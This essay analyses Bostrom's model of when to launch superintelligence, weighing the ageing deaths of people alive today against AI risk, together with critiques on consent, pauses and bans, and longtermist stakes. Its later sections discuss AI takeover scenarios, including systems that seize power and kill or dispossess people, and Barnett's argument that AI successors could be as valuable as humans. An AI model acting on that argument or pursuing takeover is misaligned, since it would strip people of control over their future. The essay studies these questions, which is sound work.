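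Many of the pauses in Bostrom's results last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years. These are the points at which he assumes progress slows down, so the lengths depend heavily on where he put them. Nobody has data on how quickly people could make a superintelligence safer once they had one.

If the developers could also shorten the first five years, the best plan from a starting risk of 20% would be to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed.

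The world might carry out only the first half of the plan, speeding up and then failing to pause. Developers who hurry towards superintelligence are probably racing one another, and the first to reach it may have rivals close behind. Bostrom acknowledges that competition would limit how long the leader could pause, and that today's leads last only a few months. If nobody can pause at the end, going faster at the start means launching with less safety research.

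Another of his models allows for uncertainty about the risk. When the system first exists, its risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test it each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. People then do best to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than choose a launch date in advance. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause.

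These imaginary tests are very weak. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Better tests would be worth more, but only if the people in charge were willing to act on a bad result.

A breakthrough against ageing that didn't require superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. Bostrom imagines that people become confident the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. A delay of fifty years would then carry about the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years would now. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusions. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He saw this as another reason to pause late rather than early.

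### Consent

Surgeons normally ask their patients before operating, but Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss asking the people whose lives a launch would risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls this omission "shockingly elitist". He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

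Replying to a similar criticism, Bostrom said that the patient in his analogy presumably does make the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can help the patient make it. He also thought the real decision would probably come from a process that was neither ideal nor fully legitimate, which left open how people should try to influence it.

People who die during a pause may not have consented to that either, but failing to provide people with a benefit is different from exposing them to a risk of death, just as the government that refused to fund Ruth's drug was different from the arsonist. A supporter of faster development replied that a pause enforced by law does more than fail to provide a benefit, and compared it to holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. This would be a good comparison if the operation endangered only patients who had agreed to it. But the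 police would be right to stop a surgeon whose operation might kill everyone in the world.

Haggstrom also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what people want. He expects that if you asked an ordinary person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would call the question crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people don't understand their own interests, and especially bad when acting on that view could kill everybody. The surveys of how long people want to live partly support him. If only a minority want to live for centuries, the others lose less from a delay than Bostrom's models assume.

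### Children and the survival of humanity

People also care about others. An old woman who would benefit from an early launch might prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more to lose. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, who can't wait as long, and that the two concerns may roughly cancel out.

This seems reasonable for concern about relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover the wish that there be people in the future at all. Bostrom left that for a separate analysis, which he hasn't published. Critics pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, so they don't ignore future generations. Defenders of the narrower view answered that governments spend far more on people alive today. They also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in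 the most direct way, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad.

Even a modest concern for future generations would change the timing a lot. One reader of the paper asked how long people should wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those who come later. In Bostrom's simplest model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, people who care only about themselves do best to wait a little over nine years and launch at a risk of 18.6%. People willing to give up that tenth could wait nearly 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%, which is two-thirds lower.

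### Killing some to benefit the rest

In Bostrom's models, an 18.6% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 18.6% of people, or 1.5 billion. Almost everyone would refuse to kill 1.5 billion people at random so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. A reader of the paper pointed out that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the 18.6% chance of extinction is worse, because the survivors of the killing could have children. So if the killing is monstrous, it is hard to see how launching an AI with an 18.6% chance of causing extinction could be acceptable.

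Bostrom answered that his 97% limit shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. He also suggested that killing people at random might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same. Some people also care about equal outcomes, which the lottery would destroy.

The distinction between killing people and letting technology progress is real, but it is a better defense for a citizen who doesn't campaign for a pause, and so only allows the risk, than for a company that creates the risk by launching the system. The company can say that it doesn't intend anyone to die, but many people who ran dangerous factories didn't intend that either.

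### The narrow moral frame

Some of Bostrom's critics reject the question. One compared counting only existing people to being willing to kill anyone who stood between you and a longer life. Another argument was that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality, and we might not be here.

The comparison with a murderer is unfair, since a person-affecting view gives equal weight to every living person, not just oneself. The point about earlier generations is better. If every generation with a chance of living much longer were willing to accept an extinction risk as high as 18.6%, humanity would be unlikely to survive many such chances.

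Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thought it might deserve some weight alongside other moral views, so it was worth finding out what it implied. He had already examined the implications of the impersonal view in several earlier papers.

Haggstrom anticipated this defence and found it infuriating. He argues that Bostrom can appear to recommend speed and then, when challenged, claim only to have done some calculations. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if powerful people may act on it. He is particularly worried about Amodei, and also criticises Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Amodei insists on pushing ahead despite a long list of dangers.

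It is legitimate to work out the consequences of a view one doesn't hold, but some of Bostrom's wording goes further. His conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. If they do count, the operation also puts the existence of all of humanity's descendants at risk.

### Pauses in practice

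Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. His models treat the launch date as something people can choose, but nobody has that much control, and trying to slow AI down could make things worse. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones. It might move the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast once development resumed. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban, which would deprive people alive today of nearly all the benefits that the models predict for them.

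He is least worried about a leading developer using some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but brings a greater risk of bureaucracy or military control. An international prohibition might prevent countries from moving the work elsewhere, but enforcing it could require a great deal of power, and it would be the hardest to end. He suggests that the United States and China might instead agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

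In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. According to Bostrom, they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though they seem to want someone to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Most people now alive would die before a fifty-year ban ended, so for them it would be much the same as a permanent one.

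Yet the proposed ban makes sense even on Bostrom's model if one accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's view that disaster is almost certain. If the risk is above 97%, the break-even rate is negative, so people alive today would be better off waiting even if safety never improved. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore support a ban without ignoring the people who would die during it.

A short pause has to lower the risk by far less to be worthwhile. If AI could save everyone who would otherwise die, about 15 million people would die because of a three-month pause. The pause would still benefit people alive today on average if it lowered the risk from 20% to about 19.87%. If it instead shifted the work to less careful developers and raised the risk, people would wait three months longer for the benefits and have a smaller chance of a long life.

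## How far the ranking of AI dangers matches the longtermist one

Longtermists and people who care only about those alive today disagree enormously about how much is at stake, but much less about which dangers are worst. Longtermists would accept a pause for a much smaller reduction in risk, yet both groups want to avoid a takeover for reasons that go well beyond the number of people it might kill.

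### The size of the stakes

In the worked example, if everyone died, people alive today would lose 328 billion years of ordinary life. Including lost benefits raises this to 11.5 trillion life-years, 35 times as much.

Longtermists also count everyone who might live later. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, began by cautiously assuming that humanity never leaves Earth. Newberry took a million years as a reasonable lifespan for our species, based partly on how long other mammals have lasted, and assumed about 11 billion lives per century. Over 10,000 centuries, that comes to about 10^14 lives, a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived.

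The estimate becomes far larger if people might settle other planets. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and it will keep shining for another five billion years. Newberry estimates that a civilisation that used this energy would contain about 10^27 lives. Digital people, meaning conscious minds that run on computers, might each need much less energy. Newberry's overall estimate, which gives some weight to digital people and to settling other galaxies, is about 10^30 lives.

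Newberry also considers a sceptic who gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. Newberry reports 10^28 expected lives for this sceptic, but 10^27 divided by 10,000 is 10^23, and the few digital people in the example add very little. Even the lower figure is a billion times the Earth-only estimate.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use three estimates of the expected number of future lives. Their main estimate is 10^24, which they think is the least that anyone could reasonably expect. The low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the Solar System, and the restricted estimate, 10^14, counts only lives on Earth. They include the smaller numbers so that their case doesn't depend entirely on tiny chances of enormous futures, as the larger estimates do. For example, a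 1 in 10,000 chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives, whereas a 50% chance of early extinction only halves the total.

We need to convert these numbers to life-years to compare them with the losses of people alive today. Newberry treats a steady population of 11 billion as 11 billion lives per century, so each life counts as about 100 life-years.

| Expected future lives | Life-years | Multiple of the ordinary years lost if everyone dies | Multiple of the full loss to people alive today |
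|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Earth only) | 10^16 | 30,000 | 870 |
| 10^18 (low) | 10^20 | 300 million | 8.7 million |
| 10^24 (main) | 10^26 | 300 trillion | 8.7 trillion |
| 10^30 (Newberry's overall estimate) | 10^32 | 3 × 10^20 | 8.7 × 10^18 |

Even on the most cautious estimate, the future is nearly a thousand times as large as everything people alive today could lose. On the main estimate, it is almost nine trillion times as large. Each person alive today would have to live for 12 quadrillion years, nearly a million times the age of the universe, to match the main estimate.

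The comparison also overstates the benefit to people alive today, because the figure of 1,400 years assumes that everyone gets the treatment, while the estimates of future lives already allow for failure. If people have only a 10% chance of benefiting from aligned AI, they can expect 176 years on average, and the Earth-only multiple rises from 870 to about 7,000.

Discounting could close most of the gap. At 1% a year, a steady population of 11 billion lasting forever would be worth 1.1 trillion discounted life-years. The 8.2 billion people now alive, with 1,400 years each on average, would be worth 765 billion, so the multiple of 870 would shrink to about 1.4. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount rate of this kind would defeat their argument, but note that moral philosophers almost unanimously reject discounting other people's well-being.

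### What the remaining gap changes

The size of the stakes matters most when preventing a takeover competes with another good cause. Greaves and MacAskill compare AI safety with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. They assume, very conservatively, that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1%, and that a billion dollars would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. On those figures, $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion. That is worth a trillion lives on their main estimate of the number of future lives and 100 lives on their Earth-only estimate, both far more than $100 of bednets would save.

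For someone who counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today, the same $100 saves 0.008 lives, a third as many as bednets. Counting lost benefits doesn't change this result if the catastrophe kills everyone, because a child saved from malaria could also live to use the medicine that aligned AI provides. The extra centuries of life make both kinds of rescue more valuable. But if the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the median in two surveys that Greaves and MacAskill cite, AI safety saves 0.41 lives per $100, about 16 times as many as bednets. Whether AI safety does better than bednets therefore depends on the probabilities for people who care only about the living, but hardly at all for longtermists.

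Counting lost benefits makes a bigger difference if the takeover would have killed no one, because someone who counted only deaths would then see no benefit from spending the $100.

The gap also affects how much longtermists should be willing to sacrifice. On the main estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by about one in nine trillion is worth as much as all the years of life that people alive today could have. One supporter of faster AI development objected that, on such numbers, everyone now alive counts for practically nothing. This is a good reason to be uneasy about acting on the largest estimates, but on the Earth-only estimate, the risk would have to fall by much more, about one in 870, to justify the same sacrifice.

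### The order of the dangers

The next table compares six outcomes with a baseline in which developers build aligned AI now and it gives everyone 1,400 years of life. It shows the average loss for each person alive today under each outcome. The last column gives the share of the long-run future's value that a longtermist might expect to lose. For takeovers, it uses Greenblatt's guess that AI systems that seized power would achieve 10 to 30% of the value that humans would have achieved by staying in control.

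| Danger | Deaths only | Deaths plus lost benefits | Longtermist loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takeover kills everyone | 40 years | 1,400 years | 70–90% |
| A takeover kills nobody but withholds the benefits | 0 | 1,360 years | 70–90% |
| A takeover kills nobody and gives everyone a long life | 0 | Near 0 | 70–90% |
| A pandemic kills 10% of people and delays aligned AI by ten years | 4 years | About 410 years | Near 0 if civilisation recovers |
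| A human group seizes power but shares the medicine | 0 | Near 0 | Anything from little to nearly all |
| A permanent ban prevents advanced AI | 0 | 1,360 years | Nearly all if people never leave Earth |

If a takeover kills everyone, each person loses all 1,400 years. If it kills nobody but withholds the medicine, people keep their ordinary 40 years and lose the other 1,360, as they would under a permanent ban. If a takeover or a human power grab gives everyone a long life, people lose no years, but they still lose their say in how the world is run.

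The pandemic requires a little more work. Bostrom's formula for delay, with the risk from AI set to zero, gives each person who survives the pandemic

(1 − e^(−0.25))/0.025 + e^(−0.25) × 1,400 ≈ 1,099 years

Since 90% of people survive, the average is 989 years, about 410 less than 1,400. The deaths account for 140 of the lost years and the delay for the other 270. At the more realistic death rate of 0.9% a year during the wait, the delay accounts for about 100 lost years, and the total loss is about 240.

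### Where the rankings agree

Even with the ten-year delay, a pandemic would have to kill 96% of people to harm those alive today as much as a takeover that killed nobody but withheld the medicine. If only deaths counted, and not lost benefits, a pandemic that killed one person would be worse than that takeover.

Longtermists also think the takeover is worse, because its effects would last. Greaves and MacAskill call a condition a persistent state if the world, once in it, would stay there for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example, but rule by a superintelligent AI could be another, because such a system could copy itself, monitor all of society and never grow old. By contrast, the population would probably recover within decades from a pandemic that killed one person in ten.

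A state that lasts for millions of years is also likely to outlast everyone alive today. Ranking AI dangers by the benefits they would lose therefore often gives the same order as longtermism, even though those benefits cover a much shorter period.

More surprisingly, the two views also agree that it makes little difference whether a takeover kills everyone. People alive today lose 1,400 years if it does and 1,360 if it doesn't. Greenblatt thinks that human extinction wouldn't make a takeover much worse for the long run either, because the value of the long run depends mostly on how the AI systems would use the universe's resources. But a discount rate of only 3% is enough to end this agreement, because being killed then matters a great deal to people alive today.

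The order of the dangers holds up better. If people have only a 10% chance of benefiting from aligned AI, they lose 176 years on average in a takeover that kills everyone, 136 in a bloodless one that withholds the medicine, and about 45 in the pandemic. If they are certain to benefit and the discount rate is 3%, they lose 14.4 discounted years in the bloodless takeover and 8.7 in the pandemic. However, the pandemic would then have to kill only about 31% of people, instead of 96%, to be as bad as the bloodless takeover.

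People who agree on which danger is worse may still disagree on which deserves more effort. For people alive today, the bloodless takeover in the table is about 3.3 times as bad as the pandemic. If the pandemic were four times as likely and just as easy to prevent, they should deal with it first. A longtermist would do the same only if the pandemic might cause extinction or leave civilisation permanently worse. Greaves and MacAskill derive a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that a pandemic will cause extinction in the next hundred years, compared with at least 1 in 1,000 for an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse.

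### Where they disagree

The two rankings differ most clearly on a takeover that gives everyone a long life. Survivors would need so few resources that the AI systems could satisfy them and keep nearly everything else. Longtermists think most of what matters depends on the resources the AI systems would keep.

This affects which safety work seems worthwhile. Suppose researchers couldn't prevent a takeover but could make the AI systems more likely to treat survivors well. If they turned a takeover that withheld the medicine into one that shared it, they would give people alive today 1,360 more years each, as much as if they had prevented the takeover. The change would be worth almost nothing to longtermists unless the systems also made better use of the rest of the universe.

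The two views differ in a similar way over human power grabs. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian country that develops superintelligence first and uses its lead to dominate the world. AI police could prevent rebellions, and an AI army would never join a coup. Before dying, the ruler could hand power to an AI system with the same goals, or have a computer run a copy of his brain. His ideology might then last as long as civilisation.

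If such a ruler shared the medicine, people alive today would lose no years of life, though they might still be miserable under his rule. If he kept it for his supporters, everyone else would lose up to 1,360 years, as they would under a misaligned AI. Lost benefits are therefore a strong reason to care whether powerful people will share, but a weak reason to care who holds power if they do. A longtermist also has to ask what the ruler would do with the next million years. He could waste most of the future if he fixed his ideology for ever, but he might do little lasting damage if he later allowed people to disagree with him.

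Once a ban on advanced AI has outlasted everyone now alive, it makes no difference to them whether it lasts another century or another million years. For a longtermist, how long the ban lasts is almost the only thing that matters. If a permanent ban kept humanity on Earth, the future might contain 10^14 lives instead of 10^24 or more, and so lose nearly all of its value. But a ban that ended after 200 years would take up only a tiny fraction of a future that could last a billion years.

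Both groups therefore have reason to fear that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban, as Bostrom warns. But only people who focus on the living have a strong objection to a long ban that is sure to end safely.

Many people find some truth in both the person-affecting and the longtermist view. Bostrom suggests that a person-affecting view might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", where someone unsure about ethics imagines giving each view a share of the votes. Both views would support preventing deadly takeovers, takeovers that withheld the benefits, and permanent bans. They would differ on long pauses, as their very different break-even rates suggest, and on how much effort to put into preventing a takeover that would treat its survivors well.

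### Diminishing returns as the real dispute

Greenblatt thinks these disagreements come from different views about diminishing returns to resources, rather than from the choice between person-affecting views and longtermism. If a person's life kept getting better in proportion to the resources devoted to it, people alive today would want the whole universe for themselves. They could use it to run vast numbers of happy copies of their own minds. But hardly anyone with a person-affecting view wants this. They want existing people to have good lives, and think that beyond some point more resources add very little.

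Newberry estimates that a Solar System full of digital people would contain about 10^30 lives, or 10^32 life-years. Divided among the 8.2 billion people now alive, that is about 10^22 years each. If all those years count equally, a takeover that gives people 1,400 years each still loses them almost all the life they could have had. The third row of the table would then match the longtermist column.

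Moderately diminishing returns don't change this. Under the formula for the value of a long life, with Bostrom's usual curvature of 0.26, 10^22 years are still worth about a hundred trillion times as much as 1,400. Logarithmic returns, where each doubling of a life adds the same value, don't change it either. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes about five doublings, but going from 1,400 to 10^22 takes more than sixty, so people would still lose 92% as much value in a takeover that gave everyone 1,400 years as in one that left them with 40. The loss becomes small only if the value of a life approaches a limit as the life gets longer. With a curvature of 2, for example, 1,400 years provide 97% of all the value a person could gain by living beyond an ordinary 40.

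Someone with a person-affecting view could reply that the copies don't benefit anyone now alive. If a computer runs ten trillion copies of Ruth, each will soon have its own experiences and relationships. It seems more natural to say that ten trillion new people now exist than that Ruth has a very full life. On the narrow view, creating happy new people doesn't make the world better, even if they all remember being Ruth.

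If that is right, a person can use only a limited part of the universe. Ruth can live only one life at a time, which takes few resources even if it lasts until the stars burn out. An AI ruler could give her that life using almost none of its resources, and then she would lose no years. (She could use more if her mind ran much faster, but still far less than if she had trillions of copies.) So people alive today might not need much of the universe even if they wanted every extra year as much as the last. This makes Greenblatt's argument less decisive, because whether copies count is partly a question about whose lives matter.

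Greenblatt's argument works better for people who care about future generations but don't think there should be as many people as possible. Someone might think that a million years of flourishing life on Earth would be nearly as good as a civilisation that filled the galaxy. They would consider extinction a terrible loss, and they don't hold a narrow person-affecting view. But if an AI took over and let humanity keep the Earth and live freely there, they might not think humanity had lost very much. They disagree with total utilitarians because they think extra people add less and less value.

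However, diminishing returns can't explain the disagreement about delay. If every extra year counts equally, Ruth's aunt loses even more by waiting, while a total utilitarian still loses almost nothing from a delay of a few decades. The disagreement is about whether it matters that the people who enjoy the future are the ones alive now.

Greenblatt's argument also suggests an easy compromise if AI is aligned. Greenblatt thinks a trillionth of the universe's resources would be plenty to let everyone live as long as they wanted and to preserve human civilisation, but is open to setting aside as much as a thousandth. Even then, longtermists would keep 99.9% for other purposes.

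### Whether AI successors could be just as good

Barnett challenges the longtermist column of the table. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the universe empty, but AI systems that killed everyone could go on to build their own civilisation. Barnett argues that, from an impartial point of view, this looks more like one group of people replacing another, as each human generation replaces the last, than like the end of the future.

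That would be little comfort if the AI systems weren't conscious, but Barnett thinks they probably would be. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a very simple worm. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information rather than what it is made of. Because developers train AI systems largely on human writing, Barnett expects them to share many of our ideas about what is good, even if their goals aren't exactly ours.

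Barnett also thinks a future in which humans control aligned AI would be poor by total utilitarian standards. Most people aren't utilitarians. They would probably use aligned AI to enrich themselves and their families, and many would want to protect wilderness rather than fill it with happy minds. A large population of AI systems with modest lives could contain more total well-being than a small population of very rich humans.

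If AI successors would create about as much value as we would, the 70–90% losses in the table fall to around zero. People alive today would then have a much stronger reason to fear a takeover than longtermists would. Longtermists should worry more about a permanent ban that prevented anyone from settling the stars, or a pandemic that killed everyone before they built successors.

Barnett has given some rough figures, without much confidence. If aligned AI tomorrow is worth 100, he puts aligned AI in a hundred years at 50, unaligned AI tomorrow at 15, and unaligned AI in a hundred years at 25. He expects AI successors to do well, but explains the drop from 100 to 15 by saying that he cares less about humanity as a species than about the people, communities and values that exist today. Much of that will be gone in a century anyway, which is why he ranks unaligned AI as less bad if it arrives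 later.

Greenblatt mainly replies that the best things in the long run will come from minds that deliberately try to create them. If happiness is only a by-product of economic activity, there will be far less of it than if someone uses the same computers to create the best lives possible. So the long-run outcome depends on how many of those in power would try to do that. Greenblatt expects humans who think carefully about ethics to agree with one another more than AI systems would agree with those humans, since training may give AI systems odd and complicated goals.

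Another participant in the debate gave a simplified example in which there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. Your values get a thousandth of the influence under human control, but their expected share is only a millionth if an AI's values are drawn at random from the million. Barnett responded that later human generations might not share your values either, since hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. That is a fair point, but people born in the next century will probably still have more in common with us than an AI with random values would. The same could be true of AI systems trained on our writing, so the example may exaggerate the difference.

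Barnett's case is weaker for AI systems that take over than for AI systems in general. If a system seizes power against people's wishes, that is a reason to expect its goals to be less valuable than a typical system's, though it doesn't prove they are worthless.

Conscious AI systems also might not have good lives. A ruling AI might use fear and stress to make its workers more productive, much as factory farms put output before the welfare of animals. Greaves and MacAskill make AI risk central to their case partly because the future population may be very large whether humans or AI systems are in charge. For the same reason, people who hold "wide" person-affecting views would tend to agree with total utilitarians about AI catastrophes. On those views, a takeover that led to trillions of miserable minds would be far worse than anything people alive today could suffer.

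It would also take a remarkable coincidence for the long-run loss to be smaller than the loss to people alive today. A human future and an AI future would have to be equal in value to within about one part in nine trillion on the main estimate of 10^24 future lives, or about one part in 870 on the Earth-only estimate. On either estimate, a difference of just 1% would be larger than everything the living could lose.

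Barnett's argument can make longtermists unsure which future is better. If they are nearly as likely to be wrong as right, the enormous stakes do little to help them decide whether to prevent a takeover. People alive today have no such doubt about a takeover that kills them or withholds the medicine, because they would be worse off no matter how happy the AI systems became.
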